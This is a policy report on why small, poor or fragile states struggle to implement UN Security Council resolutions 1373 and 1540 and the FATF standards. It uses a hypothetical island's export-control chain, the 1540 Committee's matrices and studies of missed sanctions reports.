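# Implementation gaps when universal security duties fall on low-capacity states

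## Which security duties bind every state, and what does it take to carry them out?

A universal security duty is an obligation or standard that every state must carry out inside its own borders, whatever its size or wealth. This report covers three sets. UN Security Council resolution 1373 (2001) requires states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' money. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, which includes controlling what passes through their ports. The Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, cover the financial side and have no legal force of their own.

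These duties bind low-capacity states just as they bind Germany or the United States. A low-capacity state is short of the staff, skills, money or working institutions that a duty requires. Many are poor, but some are just very small, and some are at war. The implementation gap is the difference between what a duty requires and what a state does.

### How fifteen governments can bind the rest

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent and ten elected for two years. Under the United Nations Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. In Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once it finds a threat to the peace, it can order economic and diplomatic measures under Article 41 or military action under Article 42. The Charter bars the UN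 from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

Before 2001 the Security Council mostly used Chapter VII against particular governments or in particular crises. Resolution 1373 set general rules for all states, with no end date. The Council adopted it seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, in a meeting that lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The resolution requires all states to make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorism, freeze the assets of those involved "without delay", deny them safe haven, bring them to justice, and run effective border controls. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, a former UN counter-terrorism official writing in the Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate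 Renewal*, calls the demand that states rewrite their national law unprecedented, and counts more than 40 counter-terrorism resolutions since. The text of 1373 does not address states that lack the means to comply.

The first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) set out duties for every state. States must give no support to non-state actors seeking weapons of mass destruction. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making, acquiring or moving the weapons. They must also set up domestic controls, which include accounting for sensitive materials, guarding them, policing the border against trafficking, and controlling exports, transit and transshipment (moving goods from one carrier to another in a third country on the way to their destination). Even a state with no such weapons and no nuclear industry must control its coastline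 and ports. In paragraph 7, the Council recognised that some states lack the laws, experience or resources to carry out these duties and invited others to offer help.

Lawyers ordinarily read "decides" in a Council resolution as binding and "calls upon" as a request. In Resolution 1540, the Council *decided* that states shall have export controls, but only *called upon* them to report on their progress and, "when necessary", to draw up lists of controlled goods. The resolution also leaves the standard open, because it never defines "appropriate effective", a phrase it uses five times in paragraphs 2 and 3. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), published by UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, points out that the resolution doesn't specify which materials, equipment or technologies are at issue either. The 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, approved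 its first voluntary reference guide on export controls in 2025, 21 years after the Council imposed the duty.

The FATF achieved near-universal reach in another way. FATF (2022) counted only 37 jurisdictions and two regional organisations as members, which together account for about 85% of world GDP. Other jurisdictions take part through nine regional bodies, which promote the same 40 Recommendations and assess their members by the same method. In all, 206 jurisdictions have committed themselves to the standards, nearly 170 of them without being full members of the FATF. The FATF relies on peer review and publicity where the Council relies on legal obligation. Assessors from other countries examine each jurisdiction in a mutual evaluation and publish the ratings, and a bad result can put a country on the grey list, the FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

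### One crate, eight links

Strategic trade controls, the laws on export, transit, transshipment and brokering of goods with weapons uses, show how much a state needs in place to carry out one sub-paragraph of resolution 1540. According to the *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540 Export Controls* from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), no single model exists, but every effective system needs certain elements, including a clear legal basis.

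In a hypothetical island state of 300,000 people, with a small civil service and one container port, a crate of vacuum pumps arrives on one ship, waits four days in the yard and leaves on another. Pumps like these can be used in food packing or uranium enrichment. The shipping papers list a trading company in a third country as the buyer.

The island must first change its law. Its customs act was written when the purpose of customs was to collect duty, so it covers only goods that enter the country. Legally, this crate never enters, so an officer who has doubts about it has no power to hold it. Granting that power requires a bill, and the attorney general's office has two drafters, both with a backlog of bills that are better known to voters.

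The bill has to define the goods it covers. *Where there's a will, there's a way*, an article on the World Customs Organization's training work, describes the usual solution, which is a list of controlled goods plus a "catch-all" provision that lets the government stop unlisted goods in certain circumstances. Exporting countries' lists run to hundreds of pages of engineering thresholds and are revised regularly. The island can adopt a foreign list in one line of text, but it will be harder to find a resident who can tell whether a particular pump crosses the threshold.

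The state next needs a licensing office, where someone has to judge whether the buyer is genuine and will keep the pumps. That takes practice, company records and information from other governments. Staff who handle five applications a year get very little practice, and the one officer who has learned the work may well leave for a better-paid job at a bank.

Next, someone has to notice the crate. Customs declarations use tariff codes, which governments designed for charging duty, and a single code can cover both harmless and controlled pumps. The port's managers also want containers to move fast. The World Customs Organization (WCO) reviewed enforcement problems and separated those that only senior officials can solve (policy commitment, resources, legal powers, adequate penalties) from those that working-level staff can handle. It concluded that little can happen at the working level until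 senior officials have acted. On the island, if a donor trains customs officers before parliament passes the law, the officers will be able to recognise the crate but will not be allowed to seize it. The island's small size does help in one way, because there is only one port to watch.

If officers do stop the pumps, investigators will need bank records and emails from two other countries to find out who ordered them. The police fraud unit has three detectives. The prosecutor has to prove that the shipper knew what the goods were for, and will probably need to fly in an engineer to testify. The court has a long backlog, and the maximum fine under the old customs act may be smaller than the profit on the crate.

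A rough calculation shows why the number of links matters. If each of the seven links from law to court worked four times in five, independently of the others, the chance of convicting a smuggler would be 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. Perfecting one link, for example through customs training, would raise that only to 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real links are not independent and a state can stop a crate without convicting anyone. But if the law is missing, the chance of conviction is zero, however well the other six links work.

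The eighth link is a report to the 1540 Committee in New York. The committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* prescribe no template and leave format and content to each state. This freedom also makes work for the island's foreign ministry, where a desk officer with several other UN reports to write has to work out what to ask and whom. That can involve many people. Costa Rica, a country of some five million, held a German-funded workshop on its national plan for resolution 1540 in April 2026. More than 40 participants came from nearly 20 ministries and institutions, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), the newsletter of the 1540 unit at UNODA, the UN disarmament office.

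### Reports, laws and results

Outsiders measure a state's performance by whether it has filed a report, whether it has passed the required laws, and whether those laws produce results. The 1540 Committee has a table for each state, called a matrix, which mostly covers the laws. The FATF gives separate ratings for laws and institutions (technical compliance) and for results (effectiveness).

A state can do well on any one of these measures and badly on another. It may run a port well but file no report because its foreign ministry had nobody free to write one. Another state may show only paper compliance, filing a long report on a statute that no officer has ever used. Passing a law also costs far less than achieving results, because one consultant and one parliamentary session can produce an act, while a working licensing office needs salaries every year. Among the countries that FATF had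 assessed by the end of 2021, 52% had adequate laws for revealing who really owns a company, and 9% applied them with substantial effect.

Results matter most but are the hardest measure to interpret. If the island has never prosecuted anyone for illegal transshipment, either no smuggler has used the port or nobody has noticed, and the statistics look the same in both cases. A strong state does not guarantee a good result either. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), two American specialists in international law, recalled that Iraq's secret nuclear programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and the ability to control exports were presumably at their highest. They also cited the whaling convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

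### Cannot, or will not?

A state may fail to carry out a duty because it cannot or because it chooses not to. Article 4 of the UN Charter covers both possibilities by opening membership to states "able and willing" to carry out their obligations. But the UN makes that judgement only at admission, and most low-capacity states joined decades before anyone asked them to control vacuum pumps in transit. In practice, inability and unwillingness are hard to separate. The island's treasury may be unable to afford more than two legal drafters, or the cabinet may have spent the money for a third on tourism.

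Chayes and Chayes set out what scholars now call the managerial view. They assume, and acknowledge that they are assuming, that states generally tend to keep their international commitments. Their reasons are that recalculating the costs and benefits of every rule takes considerable resources, governments negotiate terms that suit them, and officials feel bound by law. When a state falls short, the usual causes are unclear rules, limited capacity, or the time that large changes take. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions has to build an apparatus that changes what private firms and drivers do. Resolution 1540 contains both sorts of duty, to refrain in paragraph 1 and to build in paragraph 3. Their best evidence on capacity comes from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Four years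 after its signature, only about half the members had fully met the duty to report their consumption of the chemicals it restricts, and an expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

The managerial theory's remedies are clearer rules, money, training and patience. Chayes and Chayes expect compliance partly because states shape and accept the treaties they sign. That reason is weak for the duties at issue here, because only fifteen governments voted on resolution 1373, and the other UN members had consented only in the general sense that they had ratified the Charter.

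In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied with the enforcement view. They argue that high compliance rates prove little because states choose which treaties to make. They give the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in the district that cut rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The under-rehearsed orchestras had switched to easier music, so the board member should have controlled for difficulty. For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is "depth", the extent to which an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

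States have more to gain from cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need heavier penalties. A violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gains from the violation. In the paper's worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country punishes a violation for two periods. Even with permanent punishment, the deepest cut that holds is about 37%.

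Downs and colleagues use the real case of oil tankers, which the managerial school also cites in its favor. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. Then they required special ballast tanks and let ports bar or detain ships without the right certificate. A day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was both easier to check and more expensive to break, so the case does not isolate the effect of punishment, but the threat of detention very likely made some difference.

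Resolutions 1373 and 1540 make a better test than most treaties because the great majority of states had no chance to choose easier obligations. The Council may still have made the obligations easier by asking for "appropriate effective" measures without saying what that meant. For the island, export control is deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues intend, because it would not have adopted such controls on its own. It bears the cost of inspections and delayed ships, while most of the benefit goes to countries that a weapon might threaten.

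If the managerial view is right, gaps should be widest where staff and money are scarcest, and they should narrow when help arrives and the rules become clearer. If the enforcement view is right, gaps should persist wherever governments benefit from laxity, including in states with the resources to do better, and narrow when others penalize it. Both views can explain why a state would pass a law and not implement it. The law may be a first stage that working institutions take years to follow, or it may be the least a government can do to keep critics quiet. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether anyone in the same states is using the law some years after the training courses.

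## How complete is the implementation of resolution 1540?

Nearly all states have reported to the 1540 Committee, but the Committee's experts have not found all the measures that resolution 1540 requires. Their matrices record about half of the border and export controls that states should have and, for African states, much less than half of all the required measures. The UN keeps no running tally of licences refused or smugglers convicted under the resolution, so its records can't show how far states use the laws they have passed.

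### Who has filed

The deadline for first reports was 28 October 2004, six months after the Council adopted the resolution, according to the 1540 Committee. By 16 December 2005, 124 states had reported, about two-thirds of the UN's members (1540 Committee, 2005). By July 2008 the total was 155 of 192 (Arms Control Association, *UN Report Urges Progress on WMD Controls*). Twenty states had still not reported in late 2014, 17 in 2016 and 11 at the end of 2018. Mozambique submitted the 185th report by early 2022. The total was still 185 of 193 in March 2026, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from the independent organisation Security Council Report.

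The 1540 Committee wrote to the remaining eight states in May 2023 and June 2024 (1540 Committee, 2024) and again in September 2025 (1540 Committee, *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair*, 2025), but none of these letters had led to a first report by March 2026. Visits have had mixed results. The committee's chair told the UN Security Council that Malawi filed in 2014 as a direct result of one. In 2018 the committee's experts went to Mali, at its request, to help it draft a first report (1540 Committee, 2018), but Mali has still not filed one.

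The other seven are Chad, Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea, Mauritania, North Korea and Somalia. The list comes from *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* (2024), on the regional news site Horn Observer, and should still be right because the total has not changed. *Somalia, The Gambia and Guinea encouraged to comply with reporting requirements*, from the legislators' network Parliamentarians for Global Action, also lists three of these states. Both pages wrongly call the report mandatory.

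Of the eight states that have not reported, North Korea has almost certainly chosen not to, because a government that can build nuclear weapons and staff a mission in New York can write a few pages about its laws. For the seven African states, a shortage of staff or a war at home is a more likely reason. All eight look the same in the filing record, so it is a poor guide to a state's capacity and an even worse guide to how dangerous the state is.

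It is also a poor guide to the 185 states that did file. By 2022, 61 of them, a third, had filed only once. At least 31 of those 61 filed before July 2008, since only 30 states have sent a first report since then. Few states now send updates. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) gives a total of 539 first and additional reports since 2004, but only two states had sent additional information in the roughly sixteen months since the previous annual briefing. States are readier to take steps that require less work. By March 2026, 157 had named a national point of contact for the resolution, but only 39 have ever submitted a voluntary action plan.

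### How the experts fill in a matrix

States choose what to include in their reports, so the committee's Group of Experts sorts the information into a standard table to make states comparable. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* describes the procedure. The experts combine the state's own reports with other official information, including what the government has told intergovernmental organisations. They then look for a law or practice that matches each measure on the template. The state receives the draft for comment, the committee approves the agreed version, and the committee publishes it if the state consents.

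Most cells have one of four entries:

- "X" means that the committee considers the state to have taken the required steps, or that the state has cited a specific legal basis or official practice as evidence.
- "?" means that the law cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
- "NA" means that the measure does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities.
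- A blank means that the experts had too little information to enter either an X or a question mark.

An X therefore does not mean that a state has met the obligation, as the committee repeatedly warns. A blank is also inconclusive, because the state may have no such law or nobody may have told the experts about it.

The matrix that the 1540 Committee (2020) approved for Bhutan, a landlocked country with a small administration and fewer than a million people, lists 16 measures for border and export controls. Each measure has six cells, covering law and enforcement for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Of the 96 cells, 15 have an X, nine have a question mark and 72 are blank.

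All 15 Xs are based mainly on Bhutan's Customs Act of 2017, which lets officers inspect, detain and seize goods and includes some provisions on transit. The rows for control lists, a licensing authority, brokering, transshipment, end-user controls and a catch-all clause are empty. An officer at a Bhutanese border post could open and hold a crate of the vacuum pumps from the hypothetical island, but the UN's experts found no control list to check the pumps against.

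Bhutan's entries in the column headed "Enforcement and civil/criminal penalties" mostly cite legislation: the customs act's chapters on seizure and offences, and articles of the penal code. They also list the revenue and customs department and the police. A state could fill every cell in this column without ever having stopped a shipment, so a full column doesn't show that anyone applies the law.

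Bhutan sent its reports in 2009 and 2013, before its present customs act existed, so the experts must have learned of the act in some other way, perhaps from an official website or from Bhutan's comments on the draft. They might just as easily have missed it. Those 15 cells would then have rested on older law or stayed blank, even though Bhutan's border would have been just as well guarded.

### What the 2022 review found

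In 2022 the committee completed a comprehensive review (UN document S/2022/899), which added up the matrices of all member states. The table below shows, for each group of duties, the share of possible measures that the committee had on record and the kind of evidence in Bhutan's matrix.

| Duty in resolution 1540 | Measures on record, all states | Bhutan's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give non-state actors no support (paragraph 1) | 79% | Treaty ratifications and a statement of opposition |
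| Prohibit making, acquiring or moving the weapons (paragraph 2) | 77% | Constitution, ratification laws, penal code |
| Control borders and exports (paragraph 3 (c) and (d)) | 51% | Customs Act of 2017 |
| Account for and secure materials (paragraph 3 (a) and (b)) | 40% | Nuclear safeguards agreement; an environmental act, marked "?" |

States do best where they only have to refrain from something or forbid it, and worst where they have to build something. Chayes and Chayes would predict this order, so it is decent evidence for the managerial view.

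This evidence is weaker than it looks because some entries are much easier to earn than others. Bhutan gets credit under the first duty for ratifying treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and for reporting that it strongly opposes helping non-state actors. Under the second, its ratification laws count again, alongside a penal code that prescribes life imprisonment for producing weapons of mass destruction without a proper licence. Bhutan gets credit in about 60% of the cells for prohibitions and 16% of those for border and export controls. A government that doesn't intend to look for offenders can still write a prohibition, so a high score on prohibitions also fits the enforcement view.

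The 40% for securing materials is harder to interpret because many states have very little to secure. Bhutan is marked "NA" for guarding nuclear material because of its safeguards agreement, but its entries for guarding chemical and biological material are blank, and a blank could mean either an unlocked laboratory or no laboratory at all. The 51% for borders and exports is more informative because every state has a border that goods can cross.

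### Why the regional gap is hard to read

Regional averages in the 2022 review differ widely, according to the article *Towards the Next Decade* (2024) by Isabel Bosman of the South African Institute of International Affairs. The African Group had 38% of the measures on record in 2021, up from 30% in 2016. The Western European and Others Group, which also includes countries such as Australia and Canada, had 86% in both years.

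If the African Group kept gaining eight points every five years, it would reach 86% in the early 2050s, almost half a century after the Council adopted the resolution. Border and export controls would probably take longer, because Bosman reports an increase of only 4 per cent in these controls between the two reviews, one of the smallest of any region.

Even the eight-point gain may overstate how much African law changed. Between the reviews, the Central African Republic, Comoros, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Zimbabwe filed their first reports. A first report can fill cells with statutes that a country has had for decades. If each of these six states gained 25 points just by reporting existing laws, the average for the group of 54 would rise by nearly three points, over a third of the total gain. The 25-point figure is a guess, but some effect of this kind is hard to avoid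 when the data come mostly from the states themselves.

The same problem affects the comparison between regions. A European foreign ministry with a non-proliferation department will tell the committee about every relevant regulation, but a ministry with one overworked desk officer will not, so the matrix for that officer's state understates its laws. Low capacity thus lowers a state's score both because the state has fewer laws and because it leaves out some of those it has. The real gap in legislation is probably somewhat smaller than 48 points. The gap in working controls could well be larger, because a matrix does not show whether a licensing office has thirty engineers or no staff.

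One way to measure implementation is to count statutes. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, have enacted export control legislation. UNODA rightly presents this as considerable progress over the past decade, but the remaining five have not done so, in a region with some of the world's busiest ports.

The committee describes the matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance" and uses them to organise assistance and its dialogue with governments. This description is partly diplomatic, because a state that expected a public grade might refuse to comment on its matrix or to let the committee publish it. But researchers and UN officials still quote the percentages as implementation rates, because few other figures cover all 193 members.

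### Looking from outside

The best-known alternative is the Peddling Peril Index, compiled by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. It ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities on their strategic trade controls, under five headings: international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect strategic trade, the ability to prevent proliferation financing, and the adequacy of enforcement. Legislation makes up most of a matrix but is only one of the index's five headings. The institute publishes the scores without needing governments to agree to them.

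This makes the index better suited to finding compliance that exists only on paper. A state with a model export control act but no customs officers who know about it should score well under one heading and badly under two or three others. But outside researchers depend heavily on what governments and journalists publish, so the index may underrate a competent but little-publicised customs service in a small country. The institute also uses its own judgement to weight the headings, and different weights would change the ranking.

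Neither a matrix nor an index explains why some states have export controls and others do not. *Complying by Denying* (Stinnett and colleagues, 2011), a statistical study of the export controls that resolution 1540 requires, found that governments with more capacity were more likely to have adopted them. This is evidence for the managerial view and against the idea that states that lag are mostly holding out for commercial advantage.

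The study covers only the adoption of controls, not their use. Capable states also differ from weak ones in other ways that make export controls attractive. They tend to have high-technology firms whose foreign suppliers insist on such controls, and allies who would complain if they had none. Statistical methods can only partly separate these influences from capacity, because few rich states are indifferent to controls and few poor ones are eager for them. The average relationship also has exceptions, because some governments simply refuse. North Korea, for example, has ample ability to control its borders but has submitted no report.

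### Six experts for 193 states

The 1540 Committee's own lack of capacity is now part of the problem. Its Group of Experts, which prepares the matrices, should have nine members, but in March 2026 it had six, according to Security Council Report, with three vacancies still under consideration. That left one expert for every 32 states instead of every 21. The committee was already discussing vacancies in August 2024. It also had no chair in March 2026 because Council members were still negotiating who would lead each subsidiary body, so the United States gave the annual briefing as that month's Council president.

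The members also disagree about what the experts may do. Any of the fifteen committee members can block a proposal from the experts by objecting to it. The United States has argued for looser oversight, while Russia wants the experts to act under the committee's strict direction and has accused others of trying to expand their mandate. In November 2025 the United States complained that the experts could not attend regional and subregional meetings because one Council member objected. The dispute goes back to at least 2022, when *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'*, in the export control trade journal WorldECR, reported an American complaint that a single member had blocked changes to the committee's work.

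The committee is less active than it used to be. Its members and experts had taken part in 59 outreach events by late 2014, with seven more planned that year. The pandemic cut the number to 19 in 2020, most of them online. It recovered to 29 in 2022, as the 1540 Committee reported, and 32 in 2024, then fell to 26 in 2025. Funding or changed priorities may explain some of the decline since 2014, and the number of events does not measure results. Still, a visit got Malawi to file, and experts must be able to travel to make such visits.

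These people have to prepare the next comprehensive review. The Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and required one review before December 2027 and another before the mandate expires (United Nations, 2022). In December 2025, the committee agreed on how to conduct the first review. It has begun updating the matrices and has invited states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

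If states reply as rarely as they did in 2024 and 2025, the experts will have to search for new laws themselves, in dozens of languages and with a third of their posts vacant. They will find more in countries that publish their statutes online, which are mostly not the countries with the widest gaps. A low figure for Africa in 2027 could therefore mean either that parliaments had passed few laws since 2021 or that the six experts had lacked the time to find new ones.

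## Why do small and fragile states fail to report?

Most states that have failed to report to a Security Council committee on time have submitted reports to other bodies. Mauritania is one of eight states that have never reported on resolution 1540. Yet *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), published by the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows that Mauritania sent its annual chemical weapons declaration on time in both 2025 and 2026. It had nothing to declare, so the form was short. Small staffs and weak institutions explain many of the missing reports, but officials also choose which forms to fill in first.

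### What one small island owes

If the hypothetical island of 300,000 people has joined the main weapons treaties, it owes security reports to eight different bodies.

| Source of the duty | What the state sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1267 and later al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions | Report on the asset freeze, travel ban and arms embargo | Rounds in 2002 and 2003, then updates |
| Resolutions 1373 and 1624 (terrorism and incitement) | Answers to the committee's questions | Repeated rounds in the 2000s, with 90 days for each reply |
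| Resolution 1540 | First report, then updates | Once, then on request |
| North Korea sanctions | Report on steps taken | 30 to 90 days after each of eight resolutions |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declaration of chemical activities, or a nil return | By 31 March every year |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Confidence-building forms | By 15 April every year |
| Arms Trade Treaty | First report on laws, then arms imports and exports | Within a year of joining, then by 31 May every year |
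| UN small arms programme | Report on national measures | Every two years |

Some of these reports are legal obligations and others, such as the one on small arms, are political commitments, but the difference may not matter much to the desk officer who has to write them.

The reporting load is uneven because three annual reports fall due within nine weeks in spring, and the deadlines for the North Korea reports depended on when the Council passed each resolution. Five of the eight resolutions that require those reports date from March 2016 to December 2017, as Atwood, Giezendanner and Timmermans show in *The Value of Reporting* (2023). For those two years, an island state that submitted every report would have written twelve: five on North Korea, two each on chemical weapons, biological weapons and the arms trade, and one on small arms.

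If each report took ten working days, including time spent chasing other ministries, the twelve would take 120 days, or a little over a quarter of one officer's time. In a ministry with five desk officers, that is about 5% of staff time. The ten days are a guess, and the total leaves out everything the UN asks for on human rights, drugs and the climate. Still, the security reports alone seem manageable for a small ministry if it had to submit them, but it rarely has to, because a committee usually responds to a missing report with a reminder.

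The few people who handle reporting also have to attend international meetings. The Pacific Islands Forum (2025), the region's main political bloc, described an "increasingly crowded international engagement calendar" in its leaders' communiqué.

### Reporting fatigue

The Security Council made its early requests for reports in quick succession. First reports on resolution 1373 were due in December 2001, reports on the al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions followed in 2002 and 2003, and first reports on resolution 1540 were due in October 2004. CBS News reported in *58 Nations Miss Terror Deadline* that 58 states, almost all of them developing countries, missed an October 2003 deadline for further reports on resolution 1373.

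A year after the Security Council requested reports on the al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions in resolution 1455 (2003), 60 of the UN's 191 members had sent nothing. The expert team monitoring the sanctions described "a general feeling of reporting fatigue" in an assessment attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 16 December 2004 from the Chairman* (2004). Several committees were asking overlapping questions, partly because they had not coordinated. The team also thought that some governments saw the threat as remote, and it advised against another general round of reports.

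The best evidence for fatigue is in an annex to the assessment, which lists the 60 states that had not reported on the al-Qaida sanctions beside the reports they had sent on resolution 1373. All 60 had sent at least one, and 36 had sent two or more, so these governments knew how to report to the Council on terrorism but had since stopped or fallen behind. Kenya reported on resolution 1373 in March 2003 and again in March 2004 but sent nothing on the sanctions. Its officials more likely felt that they had already answered the question than thought the threat remote, because al-Qaida had bombed the American embassy in Nairobi in 1998.

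The Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions committee presumed that most of the states that had not reported lacked capacity, but it did not know what kind of help they needed. Fifteen of them had explained why in writing, according to Scoop's *States Need Help To Report On Al-Qaida, Taliban Sanctions*, and the committee's chair would not conclude that the rest lacked the will. By late 2005, 48 states had still not reported to that committee and 67 had not submitted a first report on resolution 1540, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*.

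### What 670 reports on North Korea show

The largest study of which states report comes from the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva. Atwood and colleagues counted all 670 reports that states sent to the UN's North Korea sanctions committee between 2006 and October 2022. They recorded which of the eight resolutions each report covered and compared the totals with national income, political fragility and region. They mostly did not study what the reports contained. Of the 192 states that owed reports, 62 had never sent one.

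| Income group | States | Never reported | Average resolutions covered, all states | Average, reporting states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 59 | 7 (12%) | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Upper-middle | 52 | 12 (23%) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Lower-middle | 53 | 26 (49%) | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Low | 27 | 17 (63%) | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The last column is calculated from the study's group averages. It shows that income mostly affects whether a state reports at all. The ten low-income states that did report covered slightly more resolutions than the middle-income states that did, often by addressing several in one document. The first report seems to be the hardest, perhaps because someone has to find out which ministry holds which information.

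All seven high-income states that never reported are small island countries. Five are in or near the Caribbean (Barbados, the Bahamas, Trinidad and Tobago, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Antigua and Barbuda), and the other two are Seychelles and Nauru. Barbados is richer per head than Bulgaria, whose reports covered at least six resolutions. But six of the seven have fewer than half a million people, and income per head is a poor measure of how many officials a government can spare.

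More fragile states were also less likely to have reported. The study used the Fragile States Index, which the American research group Fund for Peace compiles from political, social and economic indicators. Of the 50 least fragile states, all but Barbados and the Bahamas had reported at least once, compared with 22 of the 49 most fragile.

Atwood and colleagues conclude that fragility may matter more than income. Their data only weakly support this, because fragility and income overlap so much. The 25 least fragile states are all high-income, and 17 of the 25 most fragile are low-income. The study also compares reports going back to 2006 with fragility scores from 2022. Its evidence that fragility has a separate effect comes largely from a few countries whose circumstances changed. Venezuela, for example, sent its only report in 2016 and then became much more fragile. This may suggest that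 fragility reduces reporting, but a government in Venezuela's position had other reasons to lose interest in UN sanctions.

### Workload, weak institutions or lack of interest?

The workload explanation fits small island states best. It may also explain why African states reported least on resolution 2397, with only 11 reports from 54 states. That resolution was the last of five from 2016 and 2017, and a ministry that has just answered four similar requests may well ignore the fifth. In Europe, Asia and the Americas, the least reported resolution was an earlier one, from 2013.

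Weak institutions plausibly explain why states at war or close to it fail to report, but there are large exceptions. Sudan and Eritrea are among the 20 most fragile states in the index, yet both reported on all eight resolutions. Both have been under UN arms embargoes, which may have given them officials familiar with sanctions committees and a reason to look cooperative. Iceland, one of the least fragile states in the world, reported on only two.

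The case for lack of interest rests on what the same governments report about other subjects. By 2022, 53 of the 54 African states had sent at least one report to the UN's small arms programme, but only 24 had sent one on North Korea. In Oceania the figures were nine and four. The comparison slightly favours the small arms programme, because it began in 2001 and repeats its request every two years, and a third of the African states had reported to it no more than three times. But it shows that almost every African government can write a report about weapons. Many of these countries also have a more direct stake in small arms than in North Korea's nuclear tests, because guns kill a lot of their people.

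African states also reported most on resolution 2270, which extended the North Korea embargo to small arms. Atwood and colleagues suggest that the small-arms subject prompted them to report. This is weaker evidence, because 2270 was also among the most widely reported resolutions in Asia and the Americas.

States closer to North Korea also reported more. Its seven closest neighbours reported on all eight resolutions, while the next 13 reported on about four on average. States with one of the world's largest container ports generally reported more than others in their region. In Africa they averaged 5.7 resolutions, against 2.3 for the whole continent, and in the Americas 6.5 against 3.1. Bangladesh was an exception, with such a port but no reports. Governments with large ports may have seen more reason to care about smuggling by sea. However, a country that runs a very large port usually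 also has a big economy and a working customs service, so capacity would produce the same pattern.

A government can also be wrong about what concerns it. Between 2010 and 2021, UN experts found North Korean-linked entities active in 38 African countries, well over the number that had sent a report. By contrast, the United Nations considers the terrorism risk in the Pacific islands low because they are so isolated, so an official there may be right to give a terrorism questionnaire low priority.

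A small state can probably write only as many reports as its capacity allows, and it probably chooses the ones that serve its interests. This would explain why a ministry that doesn't report to the Council can still submit reports on small arms.

### Reports without enforcement, and enforcement without reports

A complete set of reports does not prove that a state enforces sanctions. China sent ten reports on North Korea, covering all eight resolutions, often in detail. Yet when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, analysed the UN experts' findings from 2010 to 2021, it found far more sanctions evasion activity in China than in any other Asian country. China has plenty of officials to write reports and inspect cargo, so a lack of capacity probably does not explain its record.

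Zambia, by contrast, passed a law on terrorism and proliferation in 2018 that covers some of what the sanctions committee asks about, but it had not sent the committee a report by October 2022. Namibia's law dates from 2014, but Namibia first told the committee about it in 2017. In 2016, the two countries' reporting records on North Korea would have looked the same, even though Namibia had its law and Zambia had not yet passed its 2018 law.

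Many of the reports that states do submit contain very little information. Atwood and colleagues found governments writing that they had taken all the required measures, or had passed the resolution on to the competent authorities, without naming a law or an office. Some listed disarmament treaties they had joined. Others said they had no relations with North Korea and left most of the questions unanswered.

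The al-Qaida reports had the same weakness. Of the 131 states that had reported by October 2004, 122 said they had the legal means to enforce the travel ban, but none said it had stopped a listed person at its border. The UN Security Council's sanctions committee noted that the ban might have deterred people from travelling. The committee's experts found that even the fullest reports contained more about procedure than about enforcement.

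### Attempts to lighten the load

By 2006 the Pacific Islands Forum and the Caribbean Community had complained to the Counter-Terrorism Committee about reporting fatigue, according to Security Council Report's *April 2006 Monthly Forecast* (2006). The small states in these groups objected that a 90-day deadline forced them to take staff off other work. They wanted to send one combined report to all three committees, covering resolutions 1267, 1373, 1540 and 1624, and to have their regional organisations report on region-wide measures.

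The committees left the separate reports in place and offered help writing them. In 2007 they approved a common strategy for states that reported late or not at all. Their experts held joint workshops in Dakar and Gaborone that year and drew up a table explaining how the three mandates differed, according to the UN Security Council's *Joint intervention on the cooperation between the Al-Qaida and Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2008). New reports followed, but the statement does not give a number.

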